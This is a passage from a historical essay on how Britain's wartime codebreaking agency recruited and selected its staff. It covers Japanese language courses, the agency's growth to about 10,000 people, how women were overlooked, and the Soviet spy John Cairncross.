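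The teacher of Tiltman's Japanese course was Oswald Tuck, a retired naval captain of 65 who had begun learning the language on his own initiative while serving in East Asia. Tuck had no university degree. He taught the first class, 22 men and one woman, from 2 February to 27 June 1942, beginning in a room above a gas showroom in Bedford. The few textbooks and dictionaries available were his own.

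He managed it in under five months by leaving out most of the language. The students learned the formal military Japanese they would meet in messages, including about a thousand military and diplomatic terms, but not how to hold a conversation. Donald Russell, an Oxford classicist who took a later course, recalled that he and his classmates were all quite sharp at Latin prose and simply managed to do it (Spero, 2015, *Donald Russell at Bletchley Park*). At least one later trainee, whose memories Bletchley Park has published, took a short course on codes after the language course.

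The experiment clearly succeeded as language teaching. All 23 students went on to intelligence work, most of them at Bletchley, and the agency ordered a second course. By November 1945 Tuck and his assistants had run eleven courses for more than 220 students. SOAS's estimate of five years could still have been right, because it was for training complete linguists, while Tuck was training people to read one kind of Japanese with a dictionary.

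The evidence on codebreaking is more mixed. Maurice Wiles, another Bedford student, found that the attachés' messages contained none of the Japanese characters he had worked hard to learn, because the codebreakers rendered them in the Roman alphabet. He and his colleagues felt badly equipped for the work, which needed the kind of problem-solving skill he supposed their interviewers had hoped they had gained from chess and crosswords. Russell remembered spending hours over huge sheets of paper, trying to reconstruct the string of letters that the Japanese had added to disguise the underlying code.

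The section came to read the attachés' messages well. It learned that Japan meant to use British prisoners to build the Burma railway, and in spring 1944 it read reports from Japanese officials whom the Germans had shown round the coastal defences in France. It had less success with naval messages. Of about a thousand Japanese naval messages intercepted each day in 1942, only 40 reached Bletchley, and a member of the section described its results as few and tentative. Michael Loewe, from the first Bedford class, later thought the value of the work highly questionable. The shortage of messages, which was hardly the students' fault, makes their ability difficult to judge.

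Other people learned Japanese quickly without having been picked for their classics. The BBC's *How the UK found Japanese speakers in a hurry in WW2* describes a separate six-month course for servicemen. Its organisers thought there was too little time to teach both speaking and reading, so each man learned one or the other. London University also trained school pupils in 18 months or less, as part of a programme that produced 648 Japanese experts between 1942 and 1947, according to Oba's *The Japanese War* (1995). Classics was therefore not essential, and the narrow syllabus probably explains much of their speed. The classicists may still have learned faster or better than the others, but finding out would have required giving all the groups the same examination.

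The British Academy's *Lloyd-Jones, Peter Hugh Jefferd, 1922-2009* (2018), a memoir of one of the Oxford students in the first class, reports that the Oxford men had done well in recent examinations and been recommended by the Master of Balliol. It calls some of the Cambridge students "less carefully selected". Yet Tuck kept on a Cambridge student, Eric Ceadel, as his chief assistant. One outstanding student can't show whether the careful selection was worth the trouble, but a record of how all 23 students performed might have.

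### The people missing from the lists

The British Academy has compiled a list of more than a hundred humanities scholars who worked at Bletchley, many of them classicists. The list includes only people who worked there and also had an academic career, usually afterwards, so it would leave out a classicist who struggled with codes for six months and then became a schoolteacher. Interviews with veterans have the same problem. One codebreaker told McKay, in *Telegraph crossword*, "We were very good at crosswords", and no doubt they were, but McKay was interviewing people the agency had hired.

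The evidence also leaves out able people whom the agency never tried. The novelist J. R. R. Tolkien, then an Oxford professor of Anglo-Saxon, was on the list of attendees for GC&CS's codebreaking courses in early 1939, Comer told Lomas, but did not work at Bletchley during the war. We therefore don't know how good a codebreaker he would have been.

To see why these gaps matter, suppose an agency hires 300 people, of whom 200 do well and 100 do badly. Forty of the 200 who do well are strong chess players. We can't tell whether chess skill predicts success without knowing how many of the 100 who do badly are also strong players.

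| Players among the 100 who did badly | Players who did well | Non-players who did well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 40 of 45 (89%) | 160 of 255 (63%) |
| 20 | 40 of 60 (67%) | 160 of 240 (67%) |
| 40 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 160 of 220 (73%) |

Chess players are more likely than other recruits to succeed at codebreaking in the first row, equally likely in the second and less likely in the third. A historian who knew only about the successful players would have the same forty names in every case, and so couldn't tell the three cases apart.

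Even a full staff list, failures included, would not quite show whether chess predicted skill at codebreaking, because the agency had already selected everyone on it. If recruiters accepted some people mainly for their chess and others mainly for a first-class degree in mathematics, the non-players on the staff would be unusually good mathematicians. Chess players might do no better than these colleagues, so chess would look useless even if it were a good sign of ability among people in general.

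To find out properly, the agency would have had to test people before hiring them, keep the scores from those making hiring decisions, and hire some low scorers as well as high scorers. Supervisors who had not seen the scores could then have rated everyone's work after about a year. The agency would have needed to compare people with similar degrees, because otherwise high scores might only have reflected success at university.

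A rougher version would have taken almost no effort. The agency could have given the Telegraph puzzle to the next few hundred people who arrived for codebreaking or translation, locked the answers away, and compared them a year later with the section heads' opinions of those recruits. The recruits would still have been a selected group, but the comparison would have included the ones who turned out badly. At Bedford, Tuck could have ranked the students in each class at the end of the course and asked Bletchley a year later how they were getting on. That would have tested whether the quickest learners of Japanese also made the best codebreakers.

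## How did a staff of about 200 grow to 10,000?

GC&CS grew because there were more enemy messages to read, and because the machines used to read them needed many operators. Recruiting through friends and former tutors could not supply that many people. Most of the later staff came from the armed services, from other government departments or through the Ministry of Labour, which could by then order civilians into jobs. Nobody seems to have planned for anything like 10,000 staff. Chris Smith told Anglotopia that Bletchley Park grew almost "by accident and demand".

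### The numbers

In the table, GC&CS means the whole agency, including its London offices and the outlying stations that housed many of the bombes. The last column gives the average number of staff the agency gained each month since the date in the row above.

| Date | GC&CS | Bletchley Park alone | Gain per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1919 | 53 | | |
| September 1939 | About 200 | | Less than 1 |
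| December 1940 | 674 | | 32 |
| March 1942 | 1,584 | | 61 |
| December 1942 | 3,116 | | 170 |
| December 1943 | 6,864 | | 312 |
| December 1944 | Over 10,000 | About 8,000 | At least 261 |
| January 1945 | | 8,955 | |

The totals for 1940 to 1943 come from Smith's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe* (2014), and the rest from Smith's later work. About three-quarters of the staff in December 1944 were women.

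Sources disagree about the initial number of staff. Anglotopia's interviewer puts it at 150 in 1939, and History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018) puts it at 130. Smith's figure of 200 is for the outbreak of war, after a substantial recruitment drive, so the lower figures may describe an earlier month. To reach 10,000, the staff would have grown 50-fold from 200 or 77-fold from 130.

The end point is also a little uncertain. Bletchley Park can hardly have gained almost a thousand people between December 1944 and January 1945, because the whole agency had been gaining fewer than 300 a month. The figure of 8,955 most likely includes some of the outlying stations. Smith takes it from the same published compilation as the totals for 1940 to 1943, so those totals may leave out some of the staff in London. I trust the overall pattern of growth more than any single row.

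These figures all exclude the 10,000 or so people of the Y Service, as well as contractors. The National Archives' catalogue entry for October 1942, *Staff recruitment, liaison with Cambridge University; letter from EWT to C appealing*, mentions 500 people at the British Tabulating Machine Company (BTM) who were building machinery for the agency, in addition to those on its punched-card work.

### Why the machines needed so many people

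In November 1942 the stations in Britain intercepted about 40,000 messages. The bombes completed 273 runs in 1940, 1,344 in 1941, 4,655 in 1942, 9,193 in 1943 and 15,303 in 1944. Between 1942 and 1944 the annual number of runs grew by a factor of 3.3, and GC&CS's year-end staff grew by a factor of 3.2. On this crude measure, GC&CS gained little economy of scale.

The staff grew because each new bombe needed its own crew. By the end of the war, the bombe section had 1,676 female operators and 256 male mechanics, or almost ten people per machine.

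A single German decision could create hundreds of these jobs. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth wheel to its Enigma, which multiplied the possible settings by 26. A single run on the existing bombes could now take up to 150 days of machine time. GC&CS was running twelve bombes, so finding one day's naval settings might have occupied all of them for about a fortnight, leaving none for army and air force traffic. Within a month planners proposed a new site for 49 improved machines and as many as 640 workers. The building they had opened for bombes at Bletchley that February was already too small for this plan.

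The agency put bombes at five major outstations, three near Bletchley and two further away, at Stanmore and Eastcote. The sites needed good telephone and teleprinter links so that the codebreakers could send instructions. They also needed housing for hundreds of operators, and cooks to feed them. At Bletchley, the agency ran out of local lodgings, and the army and the RAF each eventually ran a camp on the edge of the estate. The punched-card section used truckloads of cards every week and needed drivers to deliver them.

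More successful runs also meant more German text to translate, index and send out. According to Smith, the agency needed more cryptanalysts too, partly to supervise the machine operators.

Tony Comer, the former GCHQ historian, guesses in his blog post *Personnel Security at Bletchley Park* (Sigint Historian, 2022) that no more than 15% of the staff worked on intercepted material to produce intelligence. He thinks as few as 2% created or handled the finished reports. Out of 8,955 people, that would be about 1,340 and 180. The 15% can't include the bombe operators, who alone made up nearly a fifth of the staff. He thinks most of the rest kept the organisation running. Many of them worked with the intercept stations to follow how the Axis forces communicated, so that the stations' operators knew what to listen for.

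GC&CS would have grown even more without American help. By 1945 it could use 332 bombes, more than a hundred of them in America. If those machines needed crews as large as the British ones, GC&CS would have had to recruit at least another thousand people to run them itself.

### The letter to Churchill

The agency was slow to find staff for the machines. By October 1941 Turing, Welchman, Alexander and Milner-Barry had spent months asking for staff through the normal channels and had given up hope of a quick improvement. Churchill had visited Bletchley Park the month before and plainly valued the work, so on 21 October they wrote to him. In the letter, which appears in Turing, Welchman and colleagues' *Letter to Winston Churchill* (2004), they specified what they lacked.

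| Work | Staff they wanted | Effect of the shortage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punched-card work on naval Enigma | About 20 untrained women clerks at once, and a good many more later | No night shift, so the naval keys came at least 12 hours late every day |
| Decoding in Hut 6 | About 20 trained typists | Part of the Middle East traffic had gone undecoded since May |
| Testing the bombes' results | A group of Wrens, with no number given | Staff of Huts 6 and 8 had to do the testing themselves |

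They also warned that skilled men at BTM, and in the punched-card section at Bletchley, were about to lose their exemption from military service.

The two numbers add up to about forty people. GC&CS then had between 674 and 1,584 staff, so the four were asking for an increase of between 2.5% and 6%, plus some Wrens. They thought the small size of the request was part of the problem, because it was hard to persuade the authorities that a tiny section with trivial needs was important, especially when they could not say why. According to the International Churchill Society, no one in Whitehall would release people to an obscure Foreign Office department that could not describe its work.

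Milner-Barry took the letter to 10 Downing Street and handed it to one of Churchill's aides. The next day Churchill sent a note to his chief military assistant, General Ismay: "Make sure they have all they want on extreme priority". The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* reproduces the note with its red "Action This Day" label. Ismay contacted the Ministry of Labour and the Admiralty department that dealt with the Wrens. On 18 November he reported that Bletchley was getting its labour very rapidly, though not yet all of it.

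The four asked for no codebreakers. Huts 6 and 8, at least, seem to have had enough people who could find a key, but too few who could type out the messages once somebody had found it. The shortage of support staff also wasted codebreakers' time. The Admiralty could have supplied Wrens to test the bombes' results, but until it did, people in the huts had to leave their other work to do the testing.

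I would be careful about generalising from this, because the four spoke for only two sections. Other parts of the agency were desperately short of trained minds, so within three months Tiltman was looking for classicists to learn Japanese. People who appeal to a prime minister may also choose the requests that are easiest to grant.

Bombes were scarce as well. Turing had said in 1940 that he needed ten to be sure of breaking Enigma and keeping it broken, and a year later the agency had six, although the four politely wrote that Travis had kept them well supplied. So the shortage of support staff was not the only bottleneck in the autumn of 1941, though it was probably the cheapest to remove.

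The letter's effect is also hard to judge. Milner-Barry recalled that almost from that day the bombes arrived faster and the staff shortages eased. The table fits his memory, since the agency gained 61 people a month up to March 1942 and 170 a month for the rest of that year. However, Parliament also extended conscription in December 1941, and in February 1942 the German navy changed its Enigma and Travis took over from Denniston. Any of these could have raised the numbers. The four expected to get their clerks and typists eventually, and wanted Churchill's help to get them some months sooner.

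In 1941 the agency ordered the bombes first and then looked for staff. Two and a half years later, Welchman was chairing a committee that decided together which machines to order and which staff to recruit. The committee did this from May 1944 to January 1945 for the attack on German teleprinter ciphers, according to an internal report reproduced on Codes and Ciphers, a website on wartime cryptography. The report's list of staff needs includes two research cryptographers a day, thirteen construction engineers and six administrators.

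### Wrens, airwomen and borrowed staff

The navy supplied the largest group of machine operators. Smith counts 159 Wrens at GC&CS in March 1942, 613 at the end of that year, 1,874 a year later and 2,546 at the peak in the winter of 1944. Wrens accounted for almost a third of the agency's growth between March 1942 and December 1943. The Women's Auxiliary Air Force, whose members mostly ran communications equipment, had 162 women there in March 1942 and 1,553 by December 1944.

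Wrens did not normally apply to Bletchley Park. Many were sent there because, after basic training, they had said they were willing to do "special duties", a term that gave almost no idea of the work. Some sections then chose among the women the navy sent. Max Newman's section, for example, picked its Wrens by interview and set no fixed qualifications. According to an internal report that Codes and Ciphers also reproduces, it normally expected either a pass in mathematics in the School Certificate, the examination that pupils took at about sixteen, or "apparently" good social recommendations. The word "apparently" seems to reflect slight doubt about that alternative.

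The women often had to guess why they had been chosen. Norah Boswell, who operated bombes at Stanmore from March 1943, was tall for her age. In Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park*, she says she often wondered whether the navy had picked her purely for her height, because only a tall girl could reach the top row of drums.

These loose standards suited work that a careful person could learn on the job. They also meant that recruiters rarely looked for anything more, and very few of the service women moved into cryptanalysis or translation.

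Most of the servicemen came to GC&CS on loan from their own services. The service ministries and the Foreign Office had good reason to lend people because they were the main users of the intelligence. The lending department usually kept paying the salary, which kept the cost out of GC&CS's budget but led to long arguments about unequal pay.

In June 1942, 37% of the agency's staff were in uniform. By January 1945 the services supplied 5,599 of the 8,955 people at Bletchley, or 63%. But a uniform was a poor guide to who was a soldier, because officials sometimes found it simpler to put a civilian into the forces and lend him straight back. Asa Briggs, one of the Sidney Sussex men, joined the army from Cambridge as a private in 1941 and came to Bletchley in 1942. He soon rose to regimental sergeant major, though he learned what the rank meant to the rest of the army only after he had left.

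### Civilians and compulsion

That leaves about 3,350 civilians at Bletchley in January 1945, most of them nominally employed by the Foreign Office. Gwendoline Burton, one of them, started work the day after she arrived. She worked a different eight-hour shift each week, in a hut with about a dozen other British and American staff, some of them in uniform. BTM employees also moved to Bletchley. The agency's file on them, *Recruitment and security clearance of staff recruited from British Tabulating Machine Company* (The National Archives), runs from August 1940 until after the war.

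The agency filled its most junior jobs with whoever was left. Nigel de Grey, by then one of its senior managers, wrote in an internal history that the only messengers available were girls who had just left the local primary schools. They were about fourteen, and civil service rules strictly limited their hours. The agency therefore installed pneumatic tubes to carry papers between buildings, but staff in several sections thought loading and emptying the tubes was beneath them or did not bother to do it properly.

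De Grey's account, which Sigint Historian's *The Bletchley Chapter of 'People Against Uncongenial Work'* (2024) quotes at length, includes an even better example. In May 1943 the communications staff installed electric time stamps so that managers could see where papers were getting stuck. Staff had to synchronise the clocks every day. Hut 6 ignored the stamps for weeks at a time and ruined three tests of a faster delivery service that the communications staff were setting up for it. Two months after the machines arrived, somebody found that Hut 8 had locked its own in a cupboard. The leaders of these two huts had begged Churchill for clerks and typists. Their staff evidently knew that the routine work mattered, but expected other people to do it.

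Much of that routine work was as dull as any factory job, and the people who did it often knew the least about its purpose. They also could not complain about it at home. Comer therefore suspects that GC&CS would have struggled without directed labour, the wartime system that let the state order civilians into particular jobs.

*Manpower* (Parker, 1957), the official history, describes how the system worked. The Ministry of Labour registered people to find out who was available. It could issue directions (orders to take a particular job), and an Essential Work Order limited people's freedom to leave listed workplaces. The ministry extended registration to women in March 1941. Parliament made some women liable for conscription that December, and from January 1942 another order restricted how employers could hire them. GC&CS began its fastest growth a few months later.

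The government also used compulsion to fill the better jobs. In April 1943 the Ministry of Labour told its recruiting staff how to fill what it called vacancies in the Foreign Office. They were to make reluctant but strong candidates attend interviews, under Defence Regulation 80b if necessary, and to put forward anyone with suitable qualifications, whether or not that person wished to be considered. Smith links the rule to how little an unexplained desk job appealed to young men who felt they ought to be fighting.

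As applied in the instruction, Regulation 80b made reluctant candidates attend an interview. This solved a problem that had hampered the agency since 1919, because recruiters no longer had to persuade people to be interviewed for a job the recruiters could not describe. The regulation did not help interviewers judge whether a candidate would be good at the work, or ensure that the candidate would enjoy it.

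Comer's suspicion seems right to me for the machine and communications sections. By 1945 nearly two-thirds of the people at Bletchley were in the armed services and could not simply resign. If they could have, the agency would have had to keep replacing bored operators who already knew part of the secret. The argument is weaker for the cryptanalysts, because most of them found the work absorbing and many had come willingly before directed labour was fully in place.

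### Examinations for the mechanics

The mechanics who kept the machines running went through the strictest selection that anyone at Bletchley has described. There were just under 250 of them in September 1944, mostly non-commissioned officers. Few official papers on their selection survive, so the main evidence is the memories of a few men whom Smith quotes.

Ken McConnell had trained as an electrical engineer, an occupation that exempted him from military service. After Dunkirk the authorities let him volunteer for the RAF, where he worked on aircraft for two years. The RAF then picked him for secret work and gave him an examination he remembered as arduous. H. L. Swatton, a Post Office engineer, had an interview and then a practical test on several kinds of equipment. Denis Whelan, another Post Office engineer, recalled only an interview. He built devices for testing the codebreaking machines,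 which broke down often enough that he and a colleague were on call to visit the outstations.

Smith contrasts these tests with the glass of sherry that was enough for some of the cryptanalysts, and attributes the difference to class. The mechanics had not been to the right schools or universities, so nobody took their word. That is probably true, but mechanics were also easier to test. An examiner could watch an engineer mend a faulty relay without revealing what the machine was for, and the agency knew exactly what it needed a mechanic to do. It was less clear about what made a good cryptanalyst, and a realistic test would have shown outsiders the kind of problem it was trying to solve.

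### The Central Register

For scientists, the government had a more systematic method than asking friends. The Ministry of Labour kept a Central Register of people with professional and scientific qualifications. The minister, Ernest Brown, said that an advisory council drawn from the professional institutions guided its compilation and a specialist committee advised on each section (Hansard, 1939). His successor, Ernest Bevin, said the scientific part listed 28,423 people, nearly all of whom already had work (Hansard, 1940). The register was meant to move the best-qualified people who could be spared to more important work. A later minister said its wartime purpose was to divide scientific manpower in the best way between the forces and other national service (Hansard, 1946).

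GC&CS had been recruiting outside any such system. Welchman, for example, had recruited his former students directly. The harm was slight if only one small agency did this, but if every department did, the register would soon list people who had already gone elsewhere, and the ablest scientists would go to the departments with the best personal connections. The radar laboratories also wanted physicists and mathematicians.

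The agency also had a fair case, because a register can record a degree but not steadiness or discretion. The committees had to weigh the needs of different departments, but GC&CS could not tell them what its recruits would do. Welchman got round this only because he already knew Snow.

Direct approaches to universities and schools had produced the first 60 or so high-grade recruits and, by de Grey's account, many others later. He later admitted that this method had clashed with "the proper authorities" as national recruitment became more methodical. He also noticed diminishing returns, because so many of the men and women the agency would have approached had joined the services. Smith thinks de Grey meant the period after December 1941, when conscription widened. Recruiters now also had to search other universities, the armed forces and the civil service.

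Bletchley Park never quite stopped recruiting particular people whom somebody thought worth having. One file at The National Archives contains a list of such people, all likely academic candidates, and Dilly Knox's own recruiting programme, along with a bid to the Treasury for posts for a much larger official staff.

By October 1942 skilled people were hard to get by either method. That month Travis appealed to Stewart Menzies, who headed MI6 and was also responsible for GC&CS, for permission to recruit signals intelligence officers from all three services and the Foreign Office, regardless of their age, fitness, current job or whether they had already enlisted.

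The request is good evidence that the main shortage had shifted from typists, whom the leaders of Huts 6 and 8 had needed a year earlier, to officers, whom Travis needed now. Churchill's order and the conscription of women had made it much easier to find operators and clerks, but every operator who kept a bombe running created more work for the people who could interpret the results.

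## Whom did recruitment by acquaintance leave out, and whom did it wrongly trust?

Thousands of women already worked for Travis when he appealed to Menzies for officers in October 1942, but few of these women ever got to try codebreaking. Before the war, Denniston had mostly looked for men from Oxford and Cambridge. Some of those he overlooked joined the agency by other routes and became first-rate cryptanalysts. The agency also let in at least one Soviet spy, John Cairncross. He seems to have come from the civil service rather than through a don's recommendation, but he had a Cambridge degree and a good record, which recruiters tended to take as signs of loyalty.

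### The letter about London University

In 1938 Denniston wrote to a Foreign Office colleague that he would rather not inform the University of London about some vacancies, because it was "always difficult to get in touch with them" about delicate posts and the last three or four candidates from London had been quite unsatisfactory. For one post, he had not written to the women's colleges at Oxford and Cambridge either, because the agency already had a good female candidate on its staff. Smith, who found the letter, takes this to mean that one woman applicant was considered more than enough.

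Three or four people are very few to judge a university by. Even if one London candidate in four had been suitable, a group of four would have included nobody suitable about a third of the time (0.75^4 ≈ 0.32). Cambridge also had Adcock, who knew the work, while whoever chose the London candidates probably had little idea what the job was. Denniston may have been blaming London when the problem was that nobody there knew how to pick suitable candidates.

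Recruiting at Oxford and Cambridge also narrowed the search by class. Smith notes that in 1939 about three-quarters of scholarships went to pupils from public schools, which in England are private and charge fees.

Denniston had less excuse for overlooking women, because he had seen them do the work. In the early 1920s he wanted 15 men and three women as Junior Assistants. One of the first women in that grade was Emily Anderson, a former professor of German, who rose to Senior Assistant and helped set up the agency's wartime bureau in Cairo. Wendy White, whose career lasted more than thirty years, began as a supervisor of shorthand typists and became a cryptanalyst. Yet only two of the 72 people on the main emergency list of September 1939 were women. Another 18 women appeared separately as emergency clerical staff.

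Bletchley Park's Roll of Honour, which the museum there has compiled from archives and the memories of staff and their families, gives a rough idea of the grades men and women held. A researcher counted 2,107 men and 5,733 women among the Bletchley staff on it. About 11% of the men held the senior temporary grade, against 1% of the women, which is about 230 men and very roughly 60 women. Women therefore held about a fifth of these senior posts, although they made up nearly three-quarters of the staff. They held about two-thirds of the posts in the junior temporary grade.

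Those grades included managers and translators, so the figures don't count cryptanalysts alone. About twenty women certainly worked as cryptanalysts during the war, and about ten more probably did. Still, women's share rose from 3% of the emergency list to about a fifth of the senior temporary posts, which suggests that the shortage of men led the agency to notice women it could have approached in 1938.

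Personal contacts brought in some women, but mostly for other kinds of work. Milner-Barry's sister, the vice-principal of Newnham College, Cambridge, found graduates to work in Hut 6 as clerks, studying the opening lines of messages. A few debutantes came through family connections, but Dilly Knox refused to have any who owed their places to knowing someone. He also refused people in uniform, because he wanted to know how well qualified they were and couldn't judge that from their rank.

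The work given to women in uniform depended largely on which service they had joined. Under an informal agreement, the army's women's service, the Auxiliary Territorial Service (ATS), supplied traffic analysts, while the Wrens ran the bombes and the airwomen handled communications. The Wrens had a reputation as the most middle-class of the three services and the ATS as the least. Traffic analysis called for more judgment than running a bombe, so the agency would surely have given it to the Wrens if it had taken class as a guide to ability. Instead, it divided blocks of labour between the services, and a gifted mathematician who joined the Wrens could easily spend the war plugging up a bombe.

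### Clarke, Lever and Rock

Joan Clarke, Mavis Lever and Margaret Rock are Bletchley Park's best-known women cryptanalysts. The table compares them on what Denniston's recruiters cared about.

| | Joan Clarke | Mavis Lever | Margaret Rock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University | Cambridge | University College London | Bedford College, London |
| Subject | Mathematics | German, unfinished | Mathematics, second class |
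| Age on arrival in 1940 | 22 | 18 or 19 | 36 |
| Route | Welchman, who had taught her | Applied to the Foreign Office | Probably a contact in Whitehall |
| Main work | Naval Enigma, in Hut 8 | Italian naval and German secret service Enigma, under Knox | German secret service Enigma, under Knox |

Clarke was the closest to the usual type. She arrived on 17 June 1940 expecting to work for Welchman in Hut 6, but joined Turing in Hut 8. Her colleagues soon saw how good she was and moved her in with the male cryptanalysts. She worked on Banburismus, which reduced the bombes' work by laboriously comparing messages on long punched sheets. To pay her properly, her superiors had to promote her to the grade of linguist, and she delighted in answering a questionnaire with "grade linguist, languages none". She ended the war as the hut's deputy head, was appointed MBE in 1946 and later worked for GCHQ.

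Lever was studying German Romanticism when war broke out, and gave up her degree to do something useful. In Knox's section she learned to test guessed words by moving strips of letters, called rods, along the cipher text. In March 1941, when she was 19, she broke a message that gave warning of an Italian naval operation, and the British fleet won the Battle of Cape Matapan a few days later. Admiral Godfrey, the head of naval intelligence, said the victory was entirely due to Knox "and his girls". Several of these women had worked on the Italian traffic, so Lever shares the credit with them. She later reached the senior temporary grade.

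Rock would have failed almost every test Denniston's recruiters applied. She was a woman with a second-class degree from London, and she was three years older than the applicant the agency had rejected as "too old" in 1937. Lever nevertheless regarded Rock as the senior of the two of them. Rock was appointed MBE in 1945 and stayed on at GCHQ.

So two of the three had studied at the university that Denniston had been reluctant to tell about his vacancies. We know about them only because they got in anyway. We can't tell from their careers how many others like them spent the war in less suitable jobs, but their careers show that the recruiters' criteria were a poor test of ability.

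Patricia Bartley's case suggests that recruiting through acquaintances need not have favoured men. Emily Anderson noticed her intelligence and fluent German, and recruited her to work on Floradora, a German diplomatic system that the agency had long thought unbreakable. Bartley spotted several German mistakes, one of which halved the work. She broke the system and became head of the German Diplomatic Section. A male colleague tried to claim the credit, but her superiors backed her. Anderson had spotted Bartley much as Adcock spotted young men at King's. If Denniston had asked more women to look for recruits, he would probably have found more like Bartley.

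### The case for shared background

Peter Calvocoressi, the senior officer who described recruiters asking veiled questions over sherry, defended this way of recruiting. In a 1980 book, which Smith discusses, he argued that upper-middle-class schools and families taught self-discipline, duty and public service. He thought people with that upbringing could be trusted with a secret, and that this was why the story of Bletchley Park did not come out until 1974.

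Recruiting by acquaintance had some justification. The agency could not advertise and had no test for discretion, but a tutor who had known a student for three years had at least seen how that student behaved in private. An open search of all the universities would also have taken longer and let more people know that the agency existed.

Class doesn't explain the long silence very well, though. Most of the 10,000 staff were young women who hadn't been recruited through acquaintances, and they kept quiet too. The National Archives' *the secret listeners* describes couples who met at Bletchley, among them the codebreakers Oliver and Sheila Lawn, and had to keep the details of their work from each other long after the war. Many of the others had less to reveal, because they knew only their own small part. But Frederick Winterbotham, whose 1974 book made the story famous, was just the sort of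 person Calvocoressi would have expected to keep the secret. He was a retired RAF officer who had helped set up Hut 3, the section that turned army and air force decrypts into intelligence reports.

The Foreign Office, which was responsible for GC&CS, had relied on the same idea, with poor results. Lomas and Murphy, in *The Foreign Office ‘Thought Police’*, quote the former diplomat Robert Cecil, who recalled that the pre-war service was like a family, with areas into which "one did not pry". For some years a single official, a Mr Cheeseman, looked after all the code books and the security of British embassies and consulates worldwide.

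Soviet intelligence bought Foreign Office secrets from a cipher clerk, Ernest Oldham. The office dismissed him for drinking in 1932 but still let him in to visit his friends. In 1939 MI5, the domestic security service, caught a second clerk, John King. A later head of Foreign Office security blamed the practice of employing temporary staff, several of them former officers with money troubles. In 1940 the office decided that only permanent staff should handle its communications, just as GC&CS began hiring hundreds of temporary staff.

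### How John Cairncross got in

Cairncross was the son of a Scottish ironmonger. He studied at Glasgow, the Sorbonne and Cambridge, and came top in the 1936 civil service examination. He joined the Foreign Office, moved to the Treasury and then became private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister. Soviet intelligence had recruited him through Cambridge acquaintances in the 1930s, so it was looking for talent in some of the same colleges as Denniston.

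Cairncross reached Bletchley in 1942 and worked in Hut 3. His Soviet controller had encouraged him to join either GC&CS or MI6, the foreign intelligence service, according to MI5 files that The National Archives opened in January 2025 (Sigint Historian, *More Detail on Cairncross at Bletchley Park*, 2025). He therefore had his own reasons for wanting the job, whoever arranged the move.

He probably did not come through the academic network. By 1942 he had been a civil servant for about six years, and the agency regularly took people from other departments. Somebody may have recommended him, but he did not need a don to find him. He didn't see himself as one of the gentlemen either. According to Smith, he told the novelist Graham Greene in 1991 that MI5 had always struck him as "an upper class specifically English outfit".

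The case is therefore weak evidence against recruitment by acquaintance. It does not favour competitive examinations either, since Cairncross had come top of his year in one. A don who knew his abilities might well have recommended him too, and neither an examiner nor a friendly tutor was likely to discover that he was working for Moscow.

### How much damage he did

Cairncross is said to have given the Soviet Union 5,832 documents. In the best-known version of the story, the decrypts he passed helped the Red Army win the Battle of Kursk in July 1943. On his blog, Sigint Historian, Tony Comer calls the idea that Cairncross supplied enough to defeat the Germans there "risible".

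He argues that little can be learned from a single decrypt. It might show that one division was continuing operations in its sector. Analysts produced intelligence by combining hundreds or thousands of such scraps, and the service ministries in London then assessed the results. Cairncross could pass on only what crossed his desk, and it would have taken days or weeks to reach Moscow. By Comer's figures, GC&CS received 40,000 to 50,000 enemy signals a day. If each of the 5,832 documents had been a single signal, together they would have equaled 12% to 15% of one day's intake.

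The new files partly support Comer's doubts about Kursk. When Cairncross first told MI5 which battle his material had influenced, he named Kharkov instead. He also admitted giving his controller short descriptions of a couple of colleagues, which could have helped Soviet intelligence choose its next targets.

Comer's argument has a weak point. He says that a spy could pass on intelligible information only with access to the agency's numbered reports, but staff in Hut 3 wrote the reports on army and air force Enigma, so few places at Bletchley were better for a spy. Cairncross claimed that his controller was annoyed when he got himself transferred to MI6, because the material from Hut 3 was so good. Comer suspects the controller was annoyed for another reason: Moscow already had Kim Philby, a more senior Soviet agent, in the same part of MI6.

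Comer thinks the more important leak was about methods. Cairncross told the Soviet Union that Britain could break high-grade German ciphers with electromechanical machines. Soviet experts could then work out how well their own ciphers would resist a similar attack, which was useful long after any report on a German division had gone out of date. This seems a serious loss, even if the story about Kursk is wrong.

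He was still trying in 1949. That spring he invited Henry Dryden, a wartime colleague who had stayed with GCHQ, to lunch and asked whether the agency was doing as well with Soviet ciphers as it had with German ones. Dryden mumbled something about one-time pads, a cipher that nobody can break if it is used properly, and tried to give the impression that the work was hopeless.

### Need-to-know and its price

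The agency's ordinary security measures would not have stopped Cairncross. Sigint Historian's *Security at Bletchley Park* (2022) describes staff waving their passes at the gate, or handing them back through the fence to friends who had forgotten theirs. In a 1943 exercise, Home Guard attackers took down a section of the fence with a spanner.

Every recruit signed an extract from the Official Secrets Act. From early 1942 Henry Hayward, the first Senior Security Officer, also lectured each batch of newcomers a few days after they arrived. He taught them how to answer questions from their parents and from inquisitive senior officers, and told them not to act mysteriously. They then had to sign and return a declaration, and Hayward's office treated a late one as a hint that the person might be unreliable. He occasionally had all the local post opened for a week or so, and found some indiscreet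 letters but no serious breach.

The rules could be hard on people who kept them. Smith writes that Donald Michie, a young codebreaker, requested a transfer to North Africa after his father asked whether he had considered active service. Michie's superior refused, and an official visited Michie's father, who did not raise the subject again.

These measures were aimed at careless talk, and they seem to have worked well against it. But a spy could listen to the lecture and sign the declaration like anyone else. The need-to-know rule hindered spies more, because it limited what any one person could learn. Staff were not supposed to discuss their work with other sections, and those outside the small group that produced reports saw little that Moscow could have used.

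The rule also made the agency worse at its job. In a 2022 Sigint Historian post on need-to-know, Comer explains that people came to think decrypts were more valuable than other intelligence because they were more secret. As a result, the section studying German experimental weapons could not get anyone to monitor the air force networks carrying news of the V-1 flying bomb and V-2 rocket. Those messages were in plain language, so they seemed less important. Comer also thinks excessive secrecy probably helped delay the replacement of codes used in the North Atlantic after decrypts had shown that the Germans were reading them, though he says historians have not studied this enough.

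Late in the war, the section that chose which signals to intercept began sharing much more information, which helped it use the available receivers better. After the war, GCHQ removed many of the barriers between its sections and relied on vetting (official checks on whether a person can be trusted with secrets) to make this safe. It still gave extra protection to the most sensitive material.

### Was vouching worse than vetting?

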